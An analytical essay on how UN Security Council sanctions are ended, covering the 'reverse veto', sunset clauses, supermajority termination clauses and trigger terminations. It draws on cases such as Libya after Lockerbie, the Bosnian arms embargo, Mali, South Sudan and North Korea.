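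Libya offered to send the suspects to a court in a neutral country. The American and British governments rejected the idea for years, while Arab and African governments came to see it as a reasonable compromise. In February 1998 the International Court of Justice ruled that it could hear Libya's case against the two governments. The ruling gave Libya's supporters a legal argument, although the Court had not found the sanctions unlawful.

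That June the Organization of African Unity (OAU), to which almost every African state belonged, met in Burkina Faso and decided that its members would immediately stop observing the flight ban for religious and humanitarian flights and for the organization's own business. From September they would ignore it altogether unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. Several African presidents then flew to Libya without permission.

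On 24 August, a week before the OAU's deadline, the United States and Britain proposed a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges. Three days later the Council endorsed the plan unanimously. The two governments faced other pressures, including the Court's ruling and British relatives of the dead who wanted a trial anywhere rather than none. But they had resisted a neutral venue for years and gave way within eleven weeks of the OAU's decision, so the threat of open defiance probably mattered a good deal.

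The sanctions had put pressure on Libya too. Cortright and Lopez (2000), in *Learning from the Sanctions Decade*, a review of the UN sanctions of the 1990s, found that compliance with the flight ban had been nearly universal. The ban had therefore harmed Libya for six years, and the OAU could threaten to weaken it by ending African states' compliance. If African airlines had been flying to Tripoli all along, the OAU's decision would have changed little.

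The August 1998 resolution made relief unusually easy to obtain because the Council did not have to vote again. The sanctions would be suspended as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the suspects had arrived for trial and that Libya had satisfied the French judicial authorities. The suspects landed in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999, the Secretary-General reported the same day, and airlines could fly to Libya again.

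Lifting the suspended sanctions still required a resolution, and American officials made clear that they would veto one until Libya met the remaining demands, which included paying compensation and accepting responsibility. Cortright and Lopez explain that suspension was attractive because it avoided the bitter debate that a proposal to end the sanctions would have forced, and it kept some leverage over Libya. Some people at the time dismissed the distinction between suspending and lifting sanctions as semantics.

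For ordinary trade and travel, suspending the sanctions on Libya had nearly the same effect as lifting them. Reimposing them would have required a new Council decision, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Unlike the suspension the Council offered Iraq in December 1999, Libya's had no 120-day limit, so flights could continue even if members disagreed. For more than four years, the American veto therefore preserved little more than the sanctions' legal status.

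In January 2001 the Scottish court convicted one of the suspects, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, and acquitted the other. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 Lockerbie victims, in instalments. The first $4 million per victim, or $1.08 billion in all, depended on the Council lifting its sanctions. Britain proposed a draft resolution to lift them.

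France then threatened a veto. After a French court convicted six Libyans in their absence in 1999, Libya had paid about $33 million for the UTA bombing, or under $200,000 for each person killed. The Lockerbie families were now to receive about fifty times as much per victim. France held up the vote until 11 September, when the UTA families reached an agreement in principle with Libya. The Council lifted the sanctions the next day by thirteen votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining. The final UTA settlement, in January 2004, came to $170 million.

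The reverse veto is easy to see in this case because there were enough votes to lift the sanctions and France said what it wanted. France had a good case on fairness, since the victims' families in two similar crimes were being treated very differently. Its case on the terms of the sanctions was weaker, because it had originally demanded judicial cooperation, and in 1999 its authorities had agreed that Libya had done enough for the sanctions to be suspended. France was using its veto to reopen a settlement that had come to look too small.

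The delay lasted less than a month and grounded no aircraft, which is the best argument for suspension. A permanent member that holds out can still win concessions, but only from parties that need the sanctions formally ended, in this case Libya and the Lockerbie families. But suspension also removes most of the urgency to lift sanctions. If the flight ban had still been in force between 1999 and 2003, Libya's friends would have had much more reason to force a vote and make the United States cast its veto in public.

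### The Bosnian arms embargo

In Bosnia, a permanent member wanted to end a measure but could not find the votes. The Council had imposed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia in September 1991, with the Yugoslav government's consent, while the country was breaking up. The embargo still applied to Bosnia after it became independent the following spring. Legally, it applied equally to the Bosnian Serb forces fighting the Bosnian government, but they had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's heavy weaponry, so the embargo left them with most of the tanks and artillery.

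Bosnia argued that the embargo denied it the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. Britain, France and Russia thought that more weapons would mean more fighting, and British and French peacekeepers on the ground were exposed to reprisals. On 29 June 1993 five elected members (Cape Verde, Djibouti, Morocco, Pakistan and Venezuela) put to the vote a draft that would have exempted the Bosnian government. They and the United States cast the six votes in favour, and the other nine members abstained.

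The draft fell three votes short. The embargo therefore survived that day without a veto, so this was not a reverse veto. Britain, France or Russia might have vetoed the draft if three more members had supported it, and that prospect may have discouraged undecided members. But five elected members, Brazil, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand and Spain, could have supplied the three missing votes, and none of them voted yes.

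In September 1993 a judge suggested a way round the Council. Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia had appointed to sit in its genocide case at the International Court of Justice, wrote in a separate opinion that the embargo might have ceased to bind states once it began to make them accessories to genocide. The Court did not adopt this argument, which resembled Britain's theory that the sanctions on Rhodesia had lapsed but rested on a much graver reason.

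The United States gradually moved away from the embargo. In April 1994 it let Croatia know that it would not object to Iranian weapons passing through to Bosnia. Congress then passed a law barring the government from helping to enforce the embargo if the Bosnian Serbs kept rejecting a peace plan. In November American ships in the Adriatic stopped intercepting arms bound for Bosnia, though the ships of other NATO members continued to intercept them. The American government still did not supply weapons itself, so it could say that it was declining to enforce the embargo rather than breaking it.

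Congress wanted to go further, and in the summer of 1995 it passed a bill to end American observance of the embargo. President Clinton vetoed it, partly because other governments might then feel free to ignore the sanctions the United States cared about, on Iraq, Libya and Serbia. European governments were helping to enforce the trade sanctions on Serbia with customs officers posted in the surrounding countries, a programme that Cortright and Lopez rate as the most rigorous enforcement of sanctions up to that time.

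On 22 November 1995, the day after the parties agreed the Dayton peace terms, the Council voted to phase out the arms embargo. Fourteen members voted in favour and Russia abstained. By then the Bosnian government had been importing weapons for well over a year.

### Flights to Baghdad

The Council restricted flights to Iraq in September 1990 through Resolution 670. In August 2000 Iraq reopened Baghdad's main airport, and within weeks Russian and French aircraft were landing there. The French flight of 22 September carried doctors and other visitors. France had notified the sanctions committee but did not wait for its approval. Five days later a Jordanian aircraft became the first to arrive from an Arab state, and dozens more flights arrived from the Middle East and elsewhere by the end of the year.

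France and Russia justified their flights under Resolution 670, arguing that it restricted cargo and that a passenger flight needed only notice. The United States and Britain held that every flight needed the committee's consent. For ten years most governments had acted as though the American and British reading were correct. The resolution had not changed in 2000, but France and Russia were now willing to act on their own reading, and they could veto any attempt by the Council to condemn them for it.

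The flights did little for the Iraqi economy, since the UN still controlled the revenue from Iraq's legal oil exports. Cortright and Lopez, writing just before the flights began, were struck by how many governments criticised the embargo but still observed it. They thought this was partly because the embargo was easy to enforce while Iraq's neighbours kept the pipelines shut. Enforcement of the oil embargo also began to fail in late 2000, when Syria started taking Iraqi oil by pipeline outside the UN programme.

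### Erosion and its price

A measure that the Council cannot vote to end may therefore lose its effect as states stop observing it. How much it loses depends on who has to cooperate. Any government with an airport can break a flight ban, and a televised landing shows others that the penalty is small. Controls on money hold up much better when a few banks or a UN account hold the funds, because a sympathetic government elsewhere cannot release them.

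But non-compliance often has nothing to do with a blocked vote. Cortright and Lopez found that arms embargoes were the most used and least effective UN sanctions of the 1990s. The embargoes on Somalia, Liberia and Rwanda were violated from the start because neighbours supplied the side they favoured, dealers wanted the profit, and nobody enforced the rules. By contrast, the OAU's members had observed a measure for six years before announcing that they would stop, and they named the concession that would change their minds.

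Defiance can bring considerable relief. African states' refusal to comply helped to produce a trial that six years of Council reviews had not, and smuggled weapons helped the Bosnian government to survive. Even if every state complies, a rule that most members think unjust, and that survives only because one of them will veto its repeal, weakens respect for the Council and so its authority.

However, this kind of relief goes to targets that other states have reason to help. Libya had spent years cultivating African governments, and Iraq had oil contracts to offer. Sudan and Eritrea got nothing comparable and waited for the permanent members to act. Defiance also has the same weakness as lapse, because each state judges for itself. The legal scholar Antonios Tzanakopoulos argued in 2011 that states may lawfully disobey the Council as a countermeasure when it has broken international law, but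 in most cases states would also have to judge for themselves whether it had.

It is harder to show that the episodes of the 1990s did lasting damage. Within two years of the OAU's decision, the Council had imposed new sanctions on the Taliban and on Eritrea and Ethiopia. New sanctions regimes have since become rare. Ungar counts eleven in the 1990s and four in the decade to 2024, but she attributes the decline mainly to rivalry among the permanent members and resistance from elected ones.

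The dispute over Iran is better evidence of the damage, because two permanent members, China and Russia, are among the states refusing to recognise the sanctions. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing who should chair its committees. The quarrel began over the Iran committee but held up appointments to the others too, so each month's Council president had to handle their urgent business. The ten elected members and the five about to join them called it the longest such delay in the Council's history. The damage spread further than it did when African states ignored the Libyan flight ban, which affected only one sanctions regime, because China and Russia sit on every sanctions committee and each committee needs their consent to appoint a chair.

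## Sunset clauses

From May 2000 the Council tried to prevent the reverse veto by writing an end date into new sanctions resolutions. Supporters of a measure with such a sunset clause have to win a new vote to keep it in force past that date. In the earlier example, where each of the five permanent members is equally likely to favour or oppose the measure and vetoes whatever it opposes, a sunset clause raises the chance that the measure ends from 3 to 97 per cent.

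### Four resolutions in ten months

On 17 May 2000, days after Ethiopia and Eritrea resumed their border war, the Council unanimously banned arms sales to both countries for twelve months. The United Nations' *Council Calls on States to Prevent Sale, Delivery of Arms to Ethiopia* (2000) reprints the text, Resolution 1298. After the twelve months, the Council would decide whether the two governments had met its demands to stop fighting and resume talks, and whether to extend the embargo. The embargo would end sooner if the Secretary-General reported a definitive peace settlement.

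The drafters left open what would happen if the Council reached no decision at the end of the twelve months. A year later, the Council noted in a statement that the embargo "expires on 16 May 2001", meaning that it would end if members did nothing. Ethiopia and Eritrea had signed a peace agreement five months earlier, so few governments had reason to object. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the expiry stood to benefit states with arms contracts in the region, including Russia, which had delivered combat aircraft to both sides. These states did not have to vote publicly to reopen the trade.

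The Council openly debated the principle of time limits on 5 July 2000, when it banned imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone. The rebel Revolutionary United Front controlled the main diamond fields and used the stones to fund its war. Resolution 1306 set the ban for eighteen months, a limit France had requested, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN Bans S Leone Diamond* (2000). Fourteen members voted in favour and Mali abstained, for reasons unconnected with the time limit. The United Nations' *Security Council Decides to Impose Prohibition on Imports of Rough Diamonds* (2000) summarises the speeches. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said time limits made sanctions more effective and fairer. China's representative said sanctions should not be indefinite. Argentina supported the principle but would have preferred a longer term.

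In December 2000 the Council adopted Resolution 1333, which added an arms embargo, an asset freeze and other measures to its existing sanctions on the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden. The new measures would last twelve months. France's representative, Doutriaux, noted that the Council had set a time limit on sanctions for the third time that year. He called this "a new Council doctrine", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4251st meeting* (2000), and said it would help to avoid indefinite sanctions. By then France, Russia and China had tried for years to get the Iraq sanctions eased, without success.

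The fourth case was Liberia, whose government was arming the Sierra Leonean rebels and exporting their diamonds. In Resolution 1343 of March 2001 the Council unanimously banned arms sales to Liberia for fourteen months. It also banned Liberian diamonds and travel by senior officials for twelve months, starting two months after the arms embargo, so all three bans would expire in May 2002.

The Taliban and Liberia resolutions also allowed sanctions to end early if the target complied, but the Council had to determine that it had, and any permanent member could veto that decision. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Liberia Immediately Cease Support for Sierra Leone's RUF* (2001), the Liberia sanctions would end "immediately" if the Council determined that the government had met its demands. A sunset clause of this kind therefore leaves the reverse veto in place until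 the end date. If Liberia had complied in the second month, one permanent member could still have kept the sanctions in force for another year.

### Oette's case for time limits

Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, welcomed the new practice of setting time limits. He argued that it improved the legality and legitimacy of sanctions and shifted power within the Council towards the members that wanted sanctions to end.

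The legal argument for sunset clauses rests on Article 39, which requires a threat to the peace. If sanctions have no end date, that threat can disappear without the Council ever having to reassess it. A renewal vote makes the Council do so, which addresses the concern behind Britain's 1979 theory of lapse without leaving each government to decide for itself whether the threat has passed.

Liberia is a good example, because Resolution 1343 also ended an arms embargo that the Council had imposed in 1992 with no end date. In the preamble, the Council noted that the conflict behind that embargo had been resolved and that national elections had taken place. The elections were in July 1997, so the embargo had outlasted its original reason by more than three years. By 2001 the Council had a good new reason for an embargo, but until then it had not had to justify keeping the old one. Renewal is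 only a modest safeguard, though, since members can repeat last year's finding without much thought.

The legitimacy of sanctions depends on who has agreed to them. If sanctions expire after a year unless renewed, those in force have had the votes of at least nine members within the past year, no matter how much the elected membership has changed since the Council first imposed them.

Oette's point about power matters most for the reverse veto, because under a time limit the states that want the sanctions to continue must persuade every permanent member. A time limit doesn't change the number of vetoes or the temptation to use them for bargaining.

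### The American and Dutch objections

Nancy Soderberg, for the United States, argued against time limits in the July 2000 debate. Sanctions, she said, should end when the target changes its behaviour and not on "an arbitrary date on a calendar". A target that knows the date can try to outlast the Council's patience or divide its members. She added that governments find it hard to put sanctions into national law, and harder still if the Council keeps turning them on and off. She said Libya would never have handed over the Lockerbie suspects if the sanctions against it had carried a time limit.

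A rough calculation supports her. The flight ban on Libya took effect in April 1992 and the suspects arrived for trial in April 1999, so a one-year limit would have required six renewals. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, the sanctions would have had only a 53 per cent chance of surviving all six. The real chance would be higher, because a Council that renewed sanctions last year will probably do so again. But a target would still need only one renewal to fail, which it could achieve without winning over most of the Council.

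The calculation also suggests that a longer term would partly solve the problem. With a three-year limit, the Libya sanctions would have needed two renewals and had an 81 per cent chance of surviving both.

Her Libyan example is less convincing as history. African states threatened to stop observing the flight ban, and soon afterwards the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. Libya then gave up the suspects. An annual vote would have put similar pressure on the United States and Britain years earlier, which might have brought the trial sooner or ended the sanctions before Libya agreed to anything.

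The United States was also less opposed to time limits than the speech suggests. Seven weeks earlier it had co-sponsored the Ethiopia and Eritrea embargo, which had a twelve-month limit, and in December it co-sponsored the Taliban resolution with Russia. Soderberg said in July that her government had accepted the other members' view because it wanted the diamond ban.

The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, took a position between the two. He understood the unease about sanctions that lasted longer than anyone had intended, but he still opposed time limits. He favoured periodic review, in which members would discuss the sanctions regularly and the sanctions would continue unless the Council decided otherwise.

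The Council had already tried periodic reviews. It reviewed the ban on exports to Iraq every sixty days and the sanctions on Libya every 120 days, but both measures continued whenever members disagreed. A review can inform members and embarrass the one that is holding out, but it does not remove the reverse veto, because the measure still continues unless the Council votes to end it.

Oette replied to the American objection by arguing that the Council would never adopt some sanctions without a time limit. If so, sanctions that might expire too soon should be compared with no sanctions. The July debate gives this argument some support, since China's representative said he was satisfied with the limit and the United States accepted it to reach agreement. It does not prove the argument, because nobody threatened to veto a diamond ban that had no time limit.

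The Council renewed the diamond ban twice and let it expire in June 2003, citing the government's progress in controlling the diamond trade. By then the war was over and the rebels had disarmed, so they had not succeeded in waiting out the ban.

### Where the Council uses time limits

The new doctrine soon had a large exception. In January 2002, days before the new Taliban measures were due to expire, the Council replaced them with sanctions on the Taliban, bin Laden and al-Qaeda wherever they were. It promised to review these after twelve months, but only to choose between letting them continue and improving them. After the attacks of September 2001, no permanent member wanted to risk sanctions on al-Qaeda expiring, and France and Russia voted for the change.

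Over the next decade the Council put end dates on new sanctions on Liberia, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but not on those it imposed between 2004 and 2012 on Sudan, Lebanon, North Korea, Iran, Eritrea, Libya and Guinea-Bissau. Russia or China could have vetoed any of these open-ended sanctions, but neither did. This counts against a strong version of Oette's reply, because it shows that the Council could still agree on open-ended sanctions for years after 2000.

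Eritrea has been under both time-limited and open-ended sanctions. The embargo imposed in 2000 expired after a year, without a vote, while the open-ended sanctions imposed in 2009 lasted nine years. The comparison is loose because the two disputes were different, but an annual limit would at least have required supporters of the later sanctions to find nine votes each year to renew them.

Since 2013, the Council has set time limits more consistently. The five regimes it created between then and 2022, on the Central African Republic, Yemen, South Sudan, Mali and Haiti, all began with a one-year limit. The exception is an arms embargo on Yemen's Houthi movement, which the Council added in 2015 with no end date.

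Peez and Scherzinger (2025) offer a likely reason in *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023*. They interviewed experts and used a language model to classify the attitude to sanctions in 6,044 Council speeches. Russia cautiously supported UN sanctions in the 1990s but came to oppose them openly between about 2011 and 2014, after the Libyan war and the first Western sanctions on Russia. China followed in about 2021. If Russia would no longer accept open-ended sanctions, Oette's reply is stronger now than when he made it.

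The table sorts the fourteen regimes in force in late 2024, plus the disputed sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025. A panel of experts is a group of investigators the UN appoints for a fixed term to report on how states comply with the sanctions. Some regimes have a monitoring team that does similar work.

| If the Council adopts nothing | Number | Regimes |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions end, and so does the panel | 5 | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, South Sudan, Sudan |
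| Some sanctions end and others continue; the panel ends | 2 | Libya, Yemen |
| The sanctions continue, but the panel or monitoring team ends | 3 | Al-Shabaab in Somalia, Islamic State and al-Qaeda, the Taliban |
| The sanctions continue, with no panel in place | 5 | Guinea-Bissau, Iraq, Lebanon, North Korea, Iran |

Eight of the fifteen regimes were still entirely open-ended 25 years after France announced the new doctrine. Some of them matter little. The Iraqi regime covers the assets of Saddam Hussein's former government. The Council set up the Lebanese one for suspects in the 2005 murder of former prime minister Rafik Hariri and has never listed anyone under it. All five permanent members generally support the sanctions on jihadist groups. That leaves North Korea and Iran, where the permanent members disagree most and an end date would make the most difference.

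Adding a time limit to existing sanctions also takes a resolution, which any permanent member can veto. In 2023 African members and the United Arab Emirates persuaded the rest of the Council to put a time limit on the Sudan sanctions, which had been open-ended since 2004, but a single permanent member could have blocked the change. Members that want an end date are therefore best placed to get one before the first vote, when the states that want the sanctions still need everyone else's consent.

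### Mali: thirteen votes to renew

The sanctions on Mali show how a measure with a sunset clause can lapse when a permanent member stops supporting it. In 2017, at the request of Mali's government, the Council introduced travel bans and asset freezes for people who obstructed a 2015 peace agreement, and it eventually applied them to eight people. After coups in 2020 and 2021, the new military rulers turned for help to Russia and the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company. In August 2023 they asked the Council to end the sanctions.

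The panel of experts reported that month on violence against women by Malian troops and their foreign security partners. VOA, the American broadcaster, noted that these partners were believed to be Wagner. Western diplomats thought Russia's main aim was to get rid of the panel. Security Council Report's *Mali* (2023) describes two drafts before the Council on 30 August that fit that explanation. France and the United Arab Emirates proposed renewing both the sanctions and the panel, while Russia proposed renewing the sanctions for a year and dissolving the panel.

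Thirteen members, including the three African members, voted for the French and Emirati draft. China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The United Nations reported that Mozambique's representative, speaking for the three African members, said they had considered Mali's request and concluded that "at this stage, the measures should continue". Russia then cast the only vote for its own draft. Japan voted against it and the other thirteen members abstained. The travel bans and asset freezes expired the next day, and the panel's mandate ran out a month later.

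If the sanctions had been open-ended, they would have continued, since Russia could not have found nine votes to lift them. Instead, Russia alone ended a measure that thirteen members wanted to keep, which is the opposite of a reverse veto.

But eight of the other members could have voted with Russia to keep the travel bans and asset freezes for another year. They evidently preferred losing the sanctions to letting Russia remove investigators who had criticised its mercenaries. Japan's representative later complained that Russia had produced its draft at the last minute and threatened that the Council would never consider the matter again if the draft failed. The threat was serious because the sanctions were about to expire and Russia only had to wait.

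Human Rights Watch's *Russian Veto Puts Rights in Mali at Risk* (2023) called the veto a severe blow to the protection of rights. Losing the panel probably did more harm than losing the sanctions, because the sanctions applied to only eight people. Mali's government abandoned the 2015 peace agreement five months after the veto, but the agreement had been breaking down for some time, and there is no good evidence that the sanctions would have saved it.

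### South Sudan: nine votes, year after year

The sanctions on South Sudan have been at risk from abstentions. The Council imposed an arms embargo in July 2018 with nine votes in favour, the minimum required, and six abstentions. Support rose to thirteen votes in 2021, then fell to ten in 2022 and 2023 and back to nine in 2024. Russia or China could have ended the embargo by vetoing any of these renewals, but each time they abstained or voted yes.

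Ungar warned in late 2024 that the next renewal might fail, because Pakistan was about to take Japan's seat and would probably side with China and Russia. Pakistan did abstain in May 2025, but the Council still renewed the embargo with nine votes because Guyana, which had abstained the year before, voted in favour. The Council renewed it with nine votes again in 2026.

A sunset clause thus gives more power to elected members as well as to permanent ones. Seven members can end a time-limited embargo by abstaining when it comes up for renewal, but to end an open-ended one they would need two more votes and no veto from a permanent member. African governments often complain that Western states draft sanctions on their continent without consulting them. They gain most from sunset clauses, because they can ask for changes each year with some hope of getting them.

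The drawback of a sunset clause is that a minority can also end the sanctions. If one supporter had abstained in 2025, the embargo would have expired with eight members for it and none against. Ungar's organisation, the International Crisis Group, has argued that the embargo is worth keeping. It thinks that the embargo, although poorly enforced, has kept some legitimate arms dealers away from South Sudan and stopped rival groups from rearming.

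Renewal also gives permanent members something to bargain with. In 2023 Russia privately threatened to veto that year's resolution on Al-Shabaab unless Britain, which was drafting it, deleted a brief mention of Eritrea. This small demand had little to do with Al-Shabaab. Similar wording had appeared every year since 2009 without serious Russian objection, but Eritrea had since begun to vote with Russia in the General Assembly on the war in Ukraine.

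### North Korea: lasting sanctions, expiring monitors

The sanctions regime on North Korea combines the two designs. The sanctions date from 2006 and have no end date. The panel of experts that monitored them was set up in 2009 and needed a new mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

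Russia could veto the panel's renewal, but it could not lift the sanctions, because the United States would have vetoed any draft to do so that won nine votes. Before the vote, Russia offered to keep the panel if the sanctions also came up for renewal. The United States and its allies refused with good reason, since Russia could then have ended the sanctions within a year or so by vetoing their renewal. Russia was already breaching them by using North Korean weapons in Ukraine.

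Every state is still legally required to refuse North Korean arms and coal, but UN investigators no longer report on governments that break the rules. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team that October. It can publish much of the same evidence, but it does not speak for the UN, and Russia and China can dismiss it as a Western project. A 2026 veto on the panel of experts for Iran raised the same problem.

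This combination suits a permanent member that wants weaker sanctions without the blame for ending them. Russia could defend a vote to close an office in New York much more easily than a vote to free North Korea from all restrictions on its weapons trade, which would have been hard to defend even to friendly governments.

Drafters could avoid the mismatch by giving the panel the same term as the sanctions. For North Korea that would have meant an open-ended panel, which Russia could not have closed in 2024. Russia could still have interfered with the panel's staffing, because members can place holds on the appointment of individual experts, as they once did on contracts for Iraq. Ungar cites press reports that in 2021 Russia was blocking nominees to four panels at once. An open-ended panel would also create a new reverse veto, and it is debatable whether investigators should have a mandate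 that most of the Council cannot withdraw.

### Ending too early or too late

With a sunset clause, a single permanent member can no longer keep sanctions in force by vetoing their removal, but it can end them by vetoing their renewal, even if the other members want to keep them. Drafters have to decide whether sanctions that last too long would do more harm than sanctions that end too soon, before they know which members will disagree.

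Governments introduced time limits when the permanent members were unusually cooperative. Permanent members vetoed only ten drafts in the 1990s, fewer than in any other decade, according to Security Council Report. They vetoed 37 drafts and amendments between 2015 and 2024. An annual renewal that looked like a formality in 2000 now faces a real risk of veto. Hostility among the permanent members also makes an open-ended measure harder to end, so it does not favour either expiry or continuation as a general default, and the choice between them needs care.

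Ending a measure too early and keeping it too long are both hard to correct. Once the Mali sanctions had expired, bringing them back would have required a new resolution, which Russia could have vetoed. And if a permanent member insists on keeping an embargo, the others can do little except ignore it. So the harm done while either mistake lasts should carry considerable weight.

A short time limit suits a broad trade embargo, because every extra year deprives ordinary people of income, medicine and working water pumps, as it did in Iraq. If most of the Council still thinks the embargo is worthwhile, its supporters should be able to defend it regularly. Travel bans on a few named commanders do much less damage if they last too long, so a term of three or four years would be reasonable.

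Sanctions on a nuclear weapons programme are the hardest case for sunset clauses. If the sanctions expire too early, the target may buy equipment and material that cannot be recovered by a later resolution. An open-ended measure is easier to justify here, but it gives the target less reason to bargain, because one hostile permanent member can block relief however much the target concedes.

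## Letting a larger majority or an outside actor end a measure

The Council can avoid the reverse veto without setting an end date. The resolution that creates a measure can name someone who may end it later without a vote under Article 27. Caron proposed giving this power to a large majority of the Council's members, with no veto. The Council has sometimes given it to the Secretary-General and, in the best-known example, Resolution 2231, to individual states. If nobody uses the power, the measure continues, so its supporters do not have to win renewals as they do under a sunset clause.

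### Caron's modified voting clause

A modified voting clause sets the number of votes needed to end a measure. Caron had in mind a number well above nine, such as twelve.

If ending the measure takes *q* votes, any 16 − *q* members can keep it in force by withholding their votes, because only *q* − 1 members are then left to vote for ending it. That means seven members at a threshold of nine votes, four at twelve and three at thirteen. Caron mistakenly gives six for the nine-vote threshold in a footnote, but six opponents would leave nine members, enough to end the measure.

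| Votes needed to end the measure | Members who can block it | Permanent members who must agree, even if all ten elected members do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 |

If ending a measure took thirteen votes, the United States, Britain and France could keep it in force by themselves. If it took twelve, they would need one elected member to join them, and Russia and China would need two.

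In the earlier model of independent opinions, if each of the fifteen members is 90 per cent likely to want an open-ended measure ended, it ends about 59 per cent of the time under the ordinary rule and 94 per cent under a twelve-vote clause. If each member is 50 per cent likely to want it ended, the clause ends it less than 2 per cent of the time, while a time limit would end it about 97 per cent of the time. The clause therefore lets the Council override a lone holdout with little risk of ending a measure that still has substantial support.

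Twelve votes can also be harder to get than nine. If ten members vote to lift an embargo and the other five, including some permanent members, abstain, the embargo ends under the ordinary rule but would not end under the clause. Drafters should therefore keep the ordinary rule and add the clause as a second route.

In 2003, thirteen members were willing to lift the sanctions on Libya, but France held up the vote to get more money for the UTA families. If the clause had required twelve or thirteen votes, France could not have used the threat of a veto. The clause would have done much less for Iraq, where critics of the sanctions never gathered more than five votes in public. It also would not have withdrawn the authorization to use force before the 2003 invasion. Nine members criticised the coming war, but the four that openly backed it (the United States, Britain, Spain and Bulgaria) were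 just enough to prevent a twelve-vote majority.

Caron would have the resolution list, by paragraph number, the measures that the larger majority can end. If the resolution said only that twelve members could end "the sanctions", a permanent member could argue that an inspection scheme or a frozen bank account was not a sanction, and that the ordinary rule still applied to it. Settling that argument would take a substantive decision, which the same member could veto. In the UN's early years, permanent members used a similar manoeuvre, known as the double veto, in which they vetoed the preliminary finding that a question was procedural and then vetoed the question itself.

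Caron wanted extra safeguards for authorizations of force, since a government with troops abroad will fear losing its legal cover during a battle. Drafters could require more votes to end an authorization than to end sanctions, or delay the ending so that troops can withdraw safely. But Galbraith points out that if an authorization were due to end in sixty days, the states relying on it might sharply increase their attacks to finish in time.

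Caron's precedent was the UN Compensation Commission, which the Council set up in 1991 to pay victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait out of Iraqi oil revenue. The commission's governing body had the same fifteen members as the Council, but most of its decisions took nine votes and no member had a veto. The commission paid out about $52 billion under these rules, so the permanent members had been willing to give up the veto over something valuable. But dividing money among claimants is very different from ending an embargo. The Council also kept the power to close the commission, and did so in 2022 by an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed.

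### Who may act, on what standard, and how soon

A trigger termination, in Galbraith's sense, specifies who can end a measure, what standard they must apply, and how soon the measure then ends. The Council could give this power to almost anyone, from two permanent members acting together to another international organisation. It could leave them complete discretion or require them to apply a precise test, and the measure could end at once or years later. Caron's clause fits the same scheme, since it lets twelve Council members end a measure at their own discretion.

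A change in one part of a trigger can offset a change in another. Galbraith suggests that a trigger controlled by the Secretary-General, with wide discretion and a week's delay, might be about as easy to set off as one that requires two permanent members, a fairly specific standard and a two-month delay. She thinks governments might find the Secretary-General's version more legitimate.

The Council used a trigger of this kind against the Taliban in October 1999, when it adopted *Security Council resolution 1267 (1999) on the situation in Afghanistan*, which banned flights by Taliban aircraft and froze Taliban funds. Under paragraph 14, the Council "decides to terminate" these measures "once the Secretary-General reports" that the Taliban have handed over Osama bin Laden. This narrow condition required the Taliban to deliver him to a country that had indicted him, or to one that would send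 him there or bring him to justice itself. The Council also insisted that the Taliban close terrorist training camps, but it did not make this a condition for ending the sanctions.

The Taliban would have found it harder to prevent these sanctions than to end them. They were due to start on 14 November unless the Council first decided that the Taliban had complied, and any permanent member could have vetoed that decision. Once the sanctions had started, a report from the Secretary-General that the Taliban had complied would have been enough to end them.

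The Taliban never handed bin Laden over, so nobody tested the trigger. In January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, the Council ended the flight ban by an ordinary vote. Bin Laden's death in 2011 made the condition impossible to meet. If a trigger depends on one event, a permanent member can still use the reverse veto when that event becomes impossible or the measure otherwise loses its purpose.

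The Council did use such a trigger to end the arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia. After the Dayton peace talks, it adopted *Resolution 1021 (1995)*, which set a timetable that would start when the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia had formally signed the peace agreement. The full embargo would stay in place for the first ninety days. Over the next ninety, states could sell light weapons, but heavy weapons, mines and military aircraft would stay banned until a regional arms control agreement took effect. The remaining restrictions would end after the 180th day and a further report from the Secretary-General on regional stability, "unless the Council decides otherwise".

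Those last words reversed the default outcome. Russia had abstained, and the United Nations' *Security Council Decides on Phased Lifting of Arms Embargo Against Former Yugoslavia* (1995) summarises Russia's objection that lifting the embargo ran counter to a debate that had stressed peace and stability. Russia would have needed nine votes for a resolution to keep the embargo the following June, and the United States could have vetoed it.

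The 180th day fell on 11 June 1996. Two days later, Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali (1996) forwarded a progress report from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in his *Letter dated 13 June 1996 from the Secretary-General*. The report rated the parties' compliance as satisfactory overall, although they had exchanged incomplete military information and had not accredited liaison missions to one another's headquarters. The parties signed the arms control agreement in Florence on 14 June, and Boutros-Ghali sent details in his *Letter dated 17 June 1996 from the Secretary-General*. The embargo ended on 18 June.

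RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, wrote at the time that ending the measure depended on favourable reports. The resolution required only that the Secretary-General submit a report, favourable or not. This wording was probably deliberate, since requiring a favourable report would have started an argument over how favourable it had to be. It also meant that nobody had to decide whether the region was stable enough.

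The Council handled its economic sanctions on Yugoslavia differently. In Resolution 1022, adopted the same day, it suspended them and decided that it "will terminate" them on the tenth day after free elections in Bosnia. Another paragraph referred to a "subsequent Council decision" to end them. Bosnia voted on 14 September 1996, but the sanctions did not end ten days later. The Council ended them on 1 October through a new vote, on Resolution 1074, which a permanent member could have vetoed. Small differences in wording therefore determine whether a reverse veto remains. The phrase "decides to terminate" in the Taliban resolution falls between the two Yugoslav texts. Galbraith reads it as a trigger but concedes that it could be a statement of what the Council intended to do later.

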